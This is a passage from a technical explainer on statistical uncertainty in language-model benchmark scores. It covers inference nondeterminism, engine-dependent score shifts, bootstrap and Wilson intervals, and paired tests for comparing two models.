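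The largest figure, 9.15 points, is nearly three problems out of 30. A model with 50% accuracy on 30 items has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9.1 points, from the choice of items. Changing the hardware and batch size therefore moved this model's score about as much as drawing 30 new problems would. On MATH-500, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point, slightly below the 1.3 points that the choice of items would give a model with 90% accuracy.

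The 9.15-point estimate is rough and probably too high. It comes from only 12 scores, and the standard deviations within groups of three settings ranged from 3.3 to 13.5 points. If the settings affected each problem independently, the true value couldn't exceed 9.1 points, and it would reach 9.1 only if the model had a 50% chance of solving every problem. The estimate is probably this large because either the 12 scores happened to vary more than usual or some settings raised or lowered accuracy on many problems at once.

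Reasoning models are affected more because their answers are longer, which gives more opportunities for a flip, and because their top two tokens are often very close in probability, as Yuan and colleagues found. Small numerical differences also changed the length of these models' answers. On AIME'24 in BF16, the typical standard deviation of answer length across settings was more than 9,000 tokens for both reasoning models, compared with about 210 and 120 for the other two models. Some of this variation may come from the repetition loops described earlier, if an answer gets stuck in a loop in one setting and escapes it in another.

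### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to compute in FP32, which Yuan and colleagues recommend to anyone who reports a single greedy run. FP32 makes rounding errors so small that they rarely reverse the ranking of two tokens, but the order of addition can still vary. On MATH-500, the distilled Qwen model's answers differed between at least two of the 12 settings on 99.6% of items in BF16 and on 5.8% in FP32. On a set of hard programming problems, the distilled Llama model's answers still differed on 30% of items in FP32. FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It was almost as stable as full FP32 and used 34% less memory.

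Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of operations the same whatever the batch size. SGLang and vLLM, another widely used engine, both now have a mode that uses them. These kernels are slower because they divide the work the same way for one request as for hundreds, even when another division would use the GPU better. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with the faster of its two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, which announced SGLang's mode in September 2025, reports an average slowdown of 34%. In its 50-trial tests, the ordinary mode gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, and the deterministic mode always gave one.

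The slowdown can be much larger on a shared server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang and asked for determinism on only one of them. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text with the fast kernels, then recomputes recent tokens in batches of a fixed size and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. Zhao and colleagues instead pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries. One generation step took 32.6 milliseconds with their method, compared with 88.4 for batch-invariant kernels and 19.4 for an ordinary engine.

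Xin and colleagues built Detent, which reduces the slowdown further. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that much of the variation in outputs arises because the engine switches kernels or kernel settings as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values through which the batch affects this choice and fixes them in advance. After tuning for the workload, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary engine, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The outputs match only while the model, hardware, engine and tuned settings stay the same.

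Those deterministic modes don't work equally well for every model. In September 2026, *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the logits stayed identical to the last bit when the batch changed, the prompt was split into pieces, or stored computations were reused. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons in both versions tested. SGLang's passed them all in one version, but in the other it failed 381 of 384 comparisons between processing text in bulk and generating it token by token. With Gemma3-4B, both engines' modes had mismatches in every category. One cause was a kernel whose handling of the model's limited attention window depends on the longest request in the batch.

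A mismatch in these tests is a difference in the logits, which may not change a token or a score. Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. Their findings are compatible with those of Xin and colleagues, who found both modes batch-invariant on two other models. Still, evaluators can't assume from a mode's name that a particular model will give repeatable results. Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, that passed every comparison on seven models, and mathematical proofs cover much of its design. It runs on a single GPU and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

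Slower inference is not a serious problem for most benchmark runs, because nobody is waiting for each answer. An evaluator who needs identical outputs from repeated runs can usually use a deterministic mode and test it on the model being evaluated.

### What resampling the items includes

A confidence interval can be valid even when runs do not repeat exactly. Numerical noise is a form of prediction noise, so it belongs in ε_i, the part of an item's score s_i = x_i + ε_i that varies between runs. A bootstrap that resamples items uses the observed scores, which already include this noise.

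Suppose a model always gets 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 items right and 200 wrong. The other 100 depend on near-ties, and each has a 50% chance of coming out right on any run. The expected accuracy is 75%. Between reruns on the same items, accuracy would vary only because of numerical noise, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25)/1,000, or 0.5 points. The data noise, which comes from the choice of items, is about 1.27 points. Because variances add, the total standard error is √(1.27² + 0.5²), or 1.37 points.

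A single run contains about 750 ones and 250 zeros. The usual formula for the standard error gives √(0.75 × 0.25/1,000), which is also 1.37 points, and resampling the items gives nearly the same figure. The analyst doesn't need to know which 100 items were unstable. Measuring the 0.5 points in separate reruns and adding it to the interval would count the same noise twice.

This requires the numerical noise to be independent across items. The load experiment by Xin and colleagues suggests that it roughly is when only the load changes. For each of their two models, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by four items. If 16 items changed between right and wrong, each equally likely to go either way, the net change would typically be √16, or four. There is no sign in these scores that either model generally did better under one load than another.

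*REEL* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about videos, computes its intervals by resampling whole videos. It describes them as covering variation across videos but not across repeated runs. When the study reran models at temperature 0, up to 2.8% of answers changed. But the intervals already include this variation to the extent that the changes affected each video independently.

### What it misses

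A bootstrap over items can't detect a shift shared by the whole run. Suppose one serving setup shifts a model's average score by b, so that s_i = x_i + b + ε_i. Every item's score comes from that run, so every resample contains the same b. The interval moves by b without widening, and adding items doesn't remove the shift.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) show how large b can be. They ran five open models with five inference engines and a reference library, Hugging Face's transformers. They kept the weights, prompts, GPU and number format the same and used greedy decoding, with each engine handling one request at a time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K with transformers and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. Each score was identical on all 12 repeats, so rerunning either setup alone would not have revealed the difference.

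If an analyst treated those two runs as two different models, the gap would be 16.6 points with an unpaired standard error of about 1.8, and an item bootstrap would show a highly significant difference even though both runs used the same model. Rounding causes only part of this gap. Pape and colleagues also trace the differences to engines' default settings, which an evaluator can correct, including some that alter the logits before the engine picks a token.

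Running both models on the same engine removes one source of unfairness, but the engine may still shift their scores by different amounts. Compared with transformers, Ollama lowered GSM8K scores by 16.6 points for the distilled model, 9.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, and less than 0.1 for Qwen3 4B. Qwen3 4B's lead over the distilled model therefore grew from 12.4 points on transformers to 28.9 on Ollama.

Differences this large were unusual. Qwen3 30B's scores on GSM8K varied by only 0.09 points across all the engines, and the five models kept the order they had with transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3 4B led the distilled model by 35.9% to 33.3% with transformers but trailed it by one question with the LMDeploy engine.

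With requests sent one at a time, most engines gave identical scores on every repeat of most benchmarks, as expected. vLLM was less consistent, and its scores for Qwen3 Thinking 30B on GPQA Diamond varied by ±2.6 points between repeats. Changes in other users' load can't explain that variation. Pape and colleagues list prefix caching as one cause of differences between engines, and it could also cause differences between repeats.

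A deterministic mode doesn't remove a shared shift either, because it reproduces the same score each time, including any b the setup has added. The only way to estimate b is to run at least part of the benchmark on a second setup and compare the scores. If the scores differ by much more than independent flips could explain, the result depends on the engine as well as the model.

### What to record

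Papers often leave out the information needed to repeat a greedy run. Verma, drawing on a survey by Pape and colleagues, reports that among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the inference engine. Even within one engine, switching the component that computes attention changed the text on 39% to 55% of prompts in Verma's tests, compared with less than 1% on reruns with the same component.

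To make an exact repeat possible, an evaluator should record:

- the exact version of the model and its tokenizer, the chat template, and the full prompts with their item numbers
- the number format of the weights and of stored intermediate results, and any compression
- the engine and its version, the attention component, any deterministic mode, and the versions of the GPU driver and libraries
- the type and number of GPUs and how the engine divided the model between them
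- the batch size or load limits, the order of requests, and whether prefix caching was on and already contained anything
- the temperature, length limit, stopping rules and answer-extraction program

Verma warns that even a complete record doesn't guarantee identical text, although it makes differences easier to trace. The evaluator should also keep every answer and item score so that anyone can recompute the bootstrap interval without rerunning the model.

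Evaluators can't get much of this information for a hosted model. *Instability Floors* (2026), which tests medical AI agents for bias, notes that the batch depends on who else is using the service at that moment. Its measure of run-to-run instability fell to zero at temperature 0 for three of four local models, but remained at 0.027 for the fourth and 0.023 for a hosted one. An evaluator of a hosted model can record the date, provider and model version, and repeat some items at different times of day to see how many scores change.

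One repeat that gives the same results is weak evidence that a setup is deterministic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching 512-token sequences left their model's logit gaps exactly unchanged at every batch size they tried. With 384-token sequences, the gaps stayed the same in batches of 32 but changed in batches of 8 and 16. A useful check is therefore to repeat the run with a different batch size or load and report how many items' scores changed.

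## Building a bootstrap interval for one model's accuracy

An evaluator can build a bootstrap interval from the item scores of a single greedy run. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) presented the method through examples, including the variance of a median and the error rate of a classifier, that are both more complicated than accuracy.

### The algorithm

1. Start with the n item scores, each 0 or 1.
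2. Draw n scores from them at random with replacement, so that one item can appear several times and another not at all.
3. Compute the accuracy of this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B resampled accuracies, where B is often 10,000.
5. Sort the B accuracies. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the two ends of the 95% interval.

Ideally, the evaluator would draw many new sets of n items from the super-population, run the model on each, and see how much its accuracy varied. Since that is impossible, the observed items stand in for the super-population. If the model got 70% of them right, the best available guess is that it would get 70% of the super-population right too. The evaluator draws each resample of n items with replacement, so every draw is equally likely to pick any of the observed items. A typical resample leaves out about 37% of the items and repeats some of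 the others. Without replacement, every resample would contain exactly the original items and the accuracy would never change.

The resampled accuracies show how far a score on n items tends to fall from the accuracy of the pool those items were drawn from. The method assumes that this distance is about the same whether the pool is the real super-population or the observed items. Because the resampled accuracies centre on the observed accuracy, they can't show whether it is too high or too low.

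### A worked example: 140 of 200 correct

Suppose a model gets 140 of 200 items right. Each draw in a resample independently has a 0.7 probability of picking an item the model got right, so the number correct in the resample follows a binomial distribution. Its mean is 140 and its standard deviation is √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 6.5 items, which is 3.2 percentage points.

As B grows, the standard deviation of the resampled accuracies approaches the standard error from the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n). The 2.5th percentile of the binomial distribution is 127 correct and the 97.5th is 152, so the bootstrap interval runs from 63.5% to 76.0%. The normal interval, which is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 63.6% to 76.4%.

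For accuracy on independent items, then, the bootstrap is a simulation of something a formula already gives. Published intervals bear this out.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, used greedy decoding and 10,000 resamples to test a method that adds a fixed number to each token's logit. Before the change, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 30.30% ± 1.26 on 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 33.89% ± 2.50 on GSM8K. The formula gives similar margins of ±1.27 and ±2.55.

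The formula agrees less closely on their smallest test set, 45 GPQA science questions, where the model scored 22.2% ± 13.33 and the formula gives ±12.1. Each question is worth 2.2 points, so the ends of a bootstrap interval must be multiples of that. For 10 correct answers out of 45, the percentiles are 5 and 16 correct, or 11.1% and 35.6%. The interval extends 11.1 points below the score and 13.3 above it, which a single ± figure can't show.

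### How many resamples to draw

The number of resamples, B, affects only simulation error, which is the difference between the percentiles of B resamples and those of the full binomial distribution. In the example of 140 out of 200, the standard approximation gives each endpoint a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points for B = 1,000 and 0.09 for B = 10,000.

Accuracy on 200 items moves in steps of half a point, so in practice the interval's endpoints do too. With 1,000 resamples, the lower end is 63.5% about six times in ten, and usually 63% or 64% otherwise. With 10,000, it is 63.5% about 98% of the time. The upper end is less stable because 97.51% of the binomial distribution lies at or below 152 correct, which is almost exactly the 97.5% cut-off. Even with 10,000 resamples, the upper end is 76.0% about half the time and 76.5% the other half.

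A jump of half a point hardly matters in an interval 12.5 points wide. Resampling a list of zeros and ones takes so little compute that there is little reason to use fewer than 10,000 resamples. One paper used 5,000 for each interval in its simulations. An evaluator who wants others to reproduce an endpoint exactly can fix and report the random seed, or compute the binomial percentiles directly.

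Even with a million resamples, the interval would run from 63.5% to 76.0%, because every resample would be drawn from the same 200 items. Halving the interval's width would take about 800 items.

### Four ways to turn resamples into an interval

The interval described so far is the percentile interval. Statisticians have developed others that use the same resamples differently.

The basic interval assumes that the observed accuracy differs from the true accuracy in the same way that resampled accuracies differ from the observed one. In the example, the resamples range from 6.5 points below the observed 70% to 6 points above it. If the observed accuracy could likewise be up to 6.5 points too low or 6 points too high, the true accuracy lies between 64.0% and 76.5%. This is the percentile interval flipped around the observed accuracy.

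The studentized interval divides the difference between each resample's accuracy and the observed accuracy by that resample's standard error. The percentiles of these ratios replace the usual −1.96 and 1.96. In the example they are −1.91 and 1.99, which gives an interval from 63.6% to 76.2%.

The BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") interval comes from a 1987 paper by Efron. Like the percentile interval's, its endpoints come from the sorted resampled accuracies, but at adjusted percentiles. One adjustment depends on the share of resamples that fall below the observed accuracy, and the other on how skewed the item scores are. In the example, BCa uses the 2.2nd and 97.1st percentiles, which still correspond to 127 and 152 correct.

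All four methods give intervals within about half a percentage point of each other when a model gets 140 of 200 items right, but very different intervals when it gets 19 of 20 right.

| Method | 140 of 200 correct | 19 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 63.5% to 76.0% | 85% to 100% |
| Basic | 64.0% to 76.5% | 90% to 105% |
| Studentized | 63.6% to 76.2% | no usable interval |
| BCa | 63.5% to 76.0% | 75% to 100% |

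With 19 of 20 answers correct, the basic interval extends above 100%. The studentized method fails because 36% of resamples contain no wrong answers, so their standard error is zero and the studentized ratio is undefined. BCa gives the most sensible range, but its result depends on how the software treats the 38% of resamples whose accuracy equals the observed one. The BCa interval in the table counts half of these as below the observed accuracy.

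Indeed tested whether BCa improves coverage in simulations with 100 to 400 items and several runs per item. It made no measurable difference for accuracy. For Cohen's κ, which measures how far a model's labels agree with the correct ones beyond chance, it raised coverage slightly, by 0.2 to 0.5 points in every setting, although each increase on its own was small enough to be simulation noise. Indeed also warns that BCa's adjustments matter most with few items and skewed scores, but are least reliable there because they are estimated from the same data.

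For a model with middling accuracy on a few hundred items, the choice between the four methods is unimportant. With very few items or an accuracy near 0% or 100%, a method that doesn't resample is better.

### When every answer is correct

If a model gets all 20 items right, every resample also has an accuracy of 100%, because resampling can only repeat the observed scores. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from 100% to 100%. The normal interval also has zero width, because √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero when p is 1. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

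*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows the normal interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), failing on real benchmarks. These include a LangChain benchmark of 20 tasks, in which a model spells out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter, and a set of 15 problems from AIME 2025. On both, some models' normal intervals had zero width and others extended past 0% or 100%. With 20 items, the normal interval extends past 100% when a model gets 17, 18 or 19 right.

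### Wilson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval (1927) avoids this problem by computing the standard error at each possible true accuracy θ, where it is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), rather than at the observed accuracy p, as the normal interval does. The Wilson interval contains every θ for which p lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ.

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. It includes every accuracy θ that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 100%, with the standard error computed at θ. At θ = 84%, the standard error is 8.2 points, so the 16-point distance to 100% is 1.95 standard errors and 84% is included. At θ = 83%, the distance is 2.02 standard errors, which puts 83% outside the interval.

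Solving for θ gives a formula for both ends, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The midpoint of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than p is, and the difference shrinks as n grows. For 19 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%. For 140 out of 200, it runs from 63.3% to 75.9%, which is almost the same as the bootstrap interval.

Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, suggest a version simple enough to do by hand, which adds two correct and two wrong answers to the data and then uses the normal interval. This treats 140 out of 200 as 142 out of 204, which also gives 63.3% to 75.9%.

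The other method Bowyer and colleagues recommend is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution in which every true accuracy between 0% and 100% is equally plausible. After S correct answers out of n, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 140 out of 200, this interval matches the Wilson interval to one decimal place. For 20 out of 20, the Bayesian interval is 83.9% to 99.9%.

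Unlike a Wilson or bootstrap interval, a particular Beta interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, provided the uniform prior is reasonable. The interval depends on the prior, although a uniform prior has little influence with 200 items. The Python library SciPy computes both kinds of interval in a line or two of code.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage in a simulation where they knew the true accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 sets. They then computed several kinds of interval for each set, including a percentile bootstrap interval with 10,000 resamples.

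Both the bootstrap and the normal interval contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. The problem was worst with few items, but even at 100 items the nominal 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Coverage for the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% at every size.

The design favours the Beta interval, because a 95% Bayesian interval must have an average coverage of exactly 95% when the true accuracies come from the same distribution as the prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew the true accuracies from narrower distributions, including one centred on about 83%, while keeping the prior uniform. The Beta intervals were then too wide with few items, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of items grew. An interval that is somewhat too wide is usually less serious than one that is too narrow.

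The bootstrap did better in Indeed's simulations. With one run per item, the percentile interval's coverage was 95.2% for 100 items, 96.0% for 200 and 95.2% for 400. Each figure comes from 2,000 trials and has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so none is clearly different from 95%.

Indeed's simulation fixed the true accuracy at 70%, whereas Bowyer and colleagues spread it evenly from 0% to 100%. Their simulation therefore includes models that get almost everything right or almost everything wrong, for which the normal interval works poorly.

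Two checks can test whether this explains the disagreement. The first is whether a uniform spread of accuracies always produces average coverage near 92.5%. Agresti and Coull used the binomial formula to compute the normal interval's average coverage over uniformly spread accuracies. It was 92.2% at 100 items, very close to Bowyer and colleagues' result, but 87.5% at 30 items and 64.1% at 5. The Wilson interval averaged between 95.1% and 95.5% at every size they tabulated.

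The second check is whether the normal interval does well when the true accuracy is fixed at 70%. The same binomial formula gives its coverage at 100 items for any true accuracy:

| True accuracy | Coverage of the normal interval, 100 items |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94.3% |
| 70% | 95.0% |
| 80% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 87.7% |
| 99% | 63.3% |

At 70% accuracy, coverage is 95.0%, in line with what Indeed found for the bootstrap. The spread of true accuracies therefore explains nearly all of the disagreement. By a rough calculation, accuracies within 5 points of 0% or 100% account for about two thirds of the shortfall in Bowyer and colleagues' average coverage, though they make up only a tenth of the range.

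Both simulations are valid, but the more relevant one for an evaluator is the one that resembles their benchmark. The bootstrap works fine for a model that scores around 70% on 100 items, but not for one that scores 99%. A model with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of getting all 100 items right, and when it does, the bootstrap and normal intervals both shrink to a single point and miss the true value.

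### Why a few hundred items may not be enough

The full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper advises against the normal interval with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". They say they kept the wording vague to avoid implying that the method is always safe above a fixed number. Earlier work on the binomial distribution supports their caution.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the coverage of the normal interval jumps up and down instead of improving steadily. At a true accuracy of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 items but 91.9% with 40. With 100 items, coverage is 95.2% at a true accuracy of 89.4% but 91.1% at 89.3%. This jump occurs because a score of 94 out of 100, which is fairly common at either accuracy, gives an interval that starts just below 89.35% and so includes 89.4% but not 89.3%.

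The jumps can be large even on a benchmark of several hundred items. For a model with a true accuracy of 99.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 items but 79.2% with 592. The additional item slightly narrows the interval for a run with exactly one mistake, so it no longer reaches down to 99.5%. About 15% of runs have exactly one mistake, and their intervals now all miss the true value.

Textbooks often say that the normal interval is safe if the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues consider this rule unreliable. For example, 40 items at 50% accuracy satisfy it, with 20 expected answers of each kind, but the normal interval is still unreliable in that case. For 40 items or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior. For larger samples, they find that both are very similar to Agresti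 and Coull's interval, which they prefer for its simplicity.

The Wilson interval's coverage can also be too low. Agresti and Coull found that with 100 items, it drops to 83.8% at a true accuracy of 99.8%. However, coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of possible accuracies. An evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95% at every possible accuracy can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which SciPy also provides. It is usually wider than necessary, with an average coverage of 96.5% at 100 items and 99.0% at 5.

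### Whether the bootstrap is needed at all

Miller calls bootstrapping "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". For a plain average, he recommends computing the standard error directly as √(s²/n), where s² is the variance of the n item scores. This formula works for any numerical score. When every score is 0 or 1, it is almost exactly equal to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy.

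Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for 0/1 scores even on benchmarks that give partial credit, which tends to make the intervals too wide. Suppose half of the items score 0.4 and half score 0.6. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.1, but the 0/1 formula gives 0.5, so the interval is five times as wide as it should be. A bootstrap avoids this mistake because it resamples the actual scores.

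Indeed partly agrees with Miller. It recommends both the bootstrap and the formula, and finds no real difference between them for accuracy. With five runs on each of 200 items, for instance, coverage was 95.2% with the bootstrap and 94.7% with the formula. But it prefers the bootstrap if an evaluator wants a single method for every metric, because some metrics have no convenient formula and others, such as a model's average cost or response time, can have very skewed distributions. To switch metrics with the bootstrap, the evaluator changes only the line of code that computes the metric.

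Statisticians published a formula for the standard error of Cohen's κ in 1969, but researchers at Indeed know of no simple version for several runs per item. With one run on each of 100 items, coverage was 94.9% for the bootstrap and 94.6% for the formula. The bootstrap needed no change to handle five runs per item.

However, the fact that the bootstrap can produce an interval for any metric doesn't mean that the interval has the right coverage. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on the F1 score, which is common in tasks where a model has to find certain cases among many. If TP is the number of cases the model correctly flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases it misses, then

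F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 isn't an average of item scores, because one item's effect on F1 depends on all the others. In simulations with small samples, the bootstrap interval contained the true F1 too rarely. As with accuracy, this is partly because a model may make no mistakes on a small set. Every resample that contains a positive case then has an F1 of 1, and the interval has no width.

Bowyer and colleagues also propose a Bayesian interval for F1. The evaluator adds 1 to each of four counts (the three in the formula plus the items the model correctly labels negative) and uses the totals as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The evaluator then draws 2,000 sets of probabilities from that distribution, computes F1 for each, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The interval's coverage was close to the intended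 level, although the simulation again drew the true values from the prior.

These results are compatible with Indeed's because the test conditions differed. Indeed tested κ on at least 100 items, for a model that was right 70% of the time, while Bowyer and colleagues tested F1 on as few as three items and across all levels of performance. The bootstrap is a reasonable choice for an unusual metric when there are hundreds of items and the model gets many right and many wrong. Miller is right that it is unnecessary for plain accuracy, but the normal interval he recommends also fails when there are few items or the model gets nearly all of them right or wrong. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and works better in those cases.

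### What evaluation software reports

Many evaluators never choose a method, because their software prints a standard error next to each score. According to Miller's 2024 paper, OpenAI's evals framework estimated the standard error by bootstrapping, while Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, had a built-in `stderr()` metric that used the formula √(s²/n). For accuracy on a few hundred independent items, the two methods should give nearly the same standard error.

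Evaluators can also use a framework's prompts and answer checker but compute the intervals themselves. Cohen and colleagues did this with another framework, lm-evaluation-harness, and reported percentile bootstrap intervals with 10,000 resamples.

Software defaults can change between versions, so it helps to check what a printed ± means. For 140 correct out of 200, the standard error is 3.24 points, or 3.25 if the software divides by n − 1 when computing the variance. An exact match to either figure probably comes from the formula. A close figure that changes slightly each time the analysis runs probably comes from a bootstrap without a fixed seed. A figure of about 6.4 is the margin of a 95% interval, which is the standard error multiplied by 1.96. A reader who mistakes a standard error for a 95% margin will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

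## Testing the gap between two models on the same items

The uncertainty in the accuracy gap between two models depends on how often they succeed and fail on the same items, which can't be determined from their accuracies alone. An evaluator who has kept both models' scores for every item can estimate this uncertainty by resampling the items and keeping the two scores for each item together.

### The paired bootstrap

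1. Put the two models' scores side by side, so that each row holds one item and both models' scores on it.
2. Draw n row numbers at random with replacement.
3. Compute the accuracy of model A and of model B on those same rows, and record the gap, A minus B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are, say, 10,000 gaps.
5. Sort the gaps. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the two ends of the 95% interval.

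The pairing happens in steps 2 and 3, where the evaluator uses the same row numbers for both models. If a resample includes a very hard item three times and both models miss it, both accuracies fall by the same amount and the gap doesn't change. If the evaluator drew separate rows for each model, some resamples would give A easier items than B, and the gaps would usually spread out more. For accuracy, the evaluator can get the same result more simply by subtracting B's score from A's on every item and resampling the single list of differences.

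In *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Koehn (2004) described the method for comparing translation systems. The field's usual score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a system's output shares with a human translation. Like F1, BLEU isn't an average of item scores, so Koehn resampled the sentences and recomputed BLEU for both systems each time.

The same idea extends to more than two models. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) compares several ways of producing training text, with ten training runs for each. For each run, it draws 1,000 sets of item numbers and applies each set to every method.

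### Discordant items and the variance of the gap

Suppose A gets 780 of 1,000 items right and B gets 765, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. Let b be the number of items that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. Both kinds of item are called discordant. b − c must be 15, but many pairs of b and c satisfy that. The table shows two of them.

| | 105 discordant items | 45 discordant items |
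|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 750 |
| Only A right (b) | 60 | 30 |
| Only B right (c) | 45 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 175 | 205 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.02 points | 0.67 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | −0.5 to +3.5 | +0.2 to +2.8 |

The standard errors come from a short calculation. On each item, the difference between the two scores is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these differences is (b − c)/n, which is the gap. Squaring turns every −1 into +1, so the mean of the squared differences is (b + c)/n. The variance of any list of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, and the variance of an average of n independent items is the variance of one item divided by n. Therefore

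variance of the gap = ((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n

With b = 60 and c = 45, the variance is (0.105 − 0.015²)/1,000, or 0.000105, so the standard error is 0.0102. When two models have similar scores, the squared term hardly matters and the standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n, so it grows with the number of items on which the models disagree. The intervals in the table are the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A paired bootstrap gives the same intervals to one decimal place.

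An unpaired calculation adds the variances of the two accuracies, which have standard errors of 1.31 and 1.34 points. This gives a standard error of 1.87 points for the gap and an interval of 1.5 ± 3.7 points for every column of the table. The interval is correct if the two models succeed independently of each other, in which case about 352 of the 1,000 items would be discordant. The same items are usually difficult for both models, so the actual number of discordant items is normally lower.

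Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses r, the correlation between the two models' item scores:

SE(gap)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

In the example, r is 0.70 with 105 discordant items and 0.87 with 45. If the two models have equal standard errors, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. In an illustration where each model has a variance of 1/12 and r = 0.5, Miller writes that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12, a cut of half.

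Pairs of models vary widely in how often they disagree on individual items. Kotawala (2026) collected scores on the 12,032 MMLU-Pro items for the top ten models on a public leaderboard in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. The two leading models, calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b, were 1.18 points apart and disagreed on only 364 items, split 253 to 111. Lower on the leaderboard, Reflection-70B led Arcee-Blitz by 1.88 points, but they disagreed on 3,134 items, split 1,680 to 1,454. If the items are independent, the smaller gap is stronger evidence of a real difference, at 7.5 standard errors compared with 4.0.

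Kotawala also compared five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 pairwise comparisons. An unpaired comparison would typically have needed 2.15 times as many items as a paired one to detect the same gap. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, so pairing helped in every case. Pairing requires no extra evaluation because it uses the existing scores.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a comparison

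Many papers print an interval beside each model's accuracy and leave readers to compare the intervals by eye, which can lead them to miss a difference that the data support. In the example, A's interval runs from 75.4% to 80.6% and B's from 73.9% to 79.1%. With 45 discordant items, the interval for the gap excludes zero, so the data can separate the models even though these two intervals overlap for most of their length.

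Checking by eye whether the two intervals overlap is too strict, for two reasons. First, it adds the two margins of 2.6 points each, so the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 5.2 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so the correct unpaired margin is 3.7 points. Second, it ignores the pairing of items, which would lower the margin further, to 2.0 points with 105 discordant items and 1.3 points with 45.

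If two models' 95% intervals, each built as plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, don't touch, the gap between the models is significant at the 5% level. This is because the standard error of the gap can never exceed the sum of the two single-model standard errors, no matter which items each model gets right. If the intervals do overlap, the reader needs the item scores to tell whether the gap is significant.

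Some readers check instead whether B's accuracy lies inside A's interval. This ignores the noise in B's score. If the two standard errors are equal, the check gives the right margin when r is 0.5, but finds too many differences when r is lower and too few when r is higher.

On CommonsenseQA with greedy decoding, Liu and colleagues' method answered 38 more of the 1,221 items correctly than the unmodified model, and each accuracy had a margin of ±2.78 points. Those intervals overlap, and an unpaired test of the gap gives a p-value of about 0.12. A paired test would be significant at the 5% level if the two versions disagreed on fewer than about 375 items. If their successes had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 610. Both versions used the same underlying model, so fewer than 375 is quite plausible, but the published intervals don't provide the information needed to confirm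 it.

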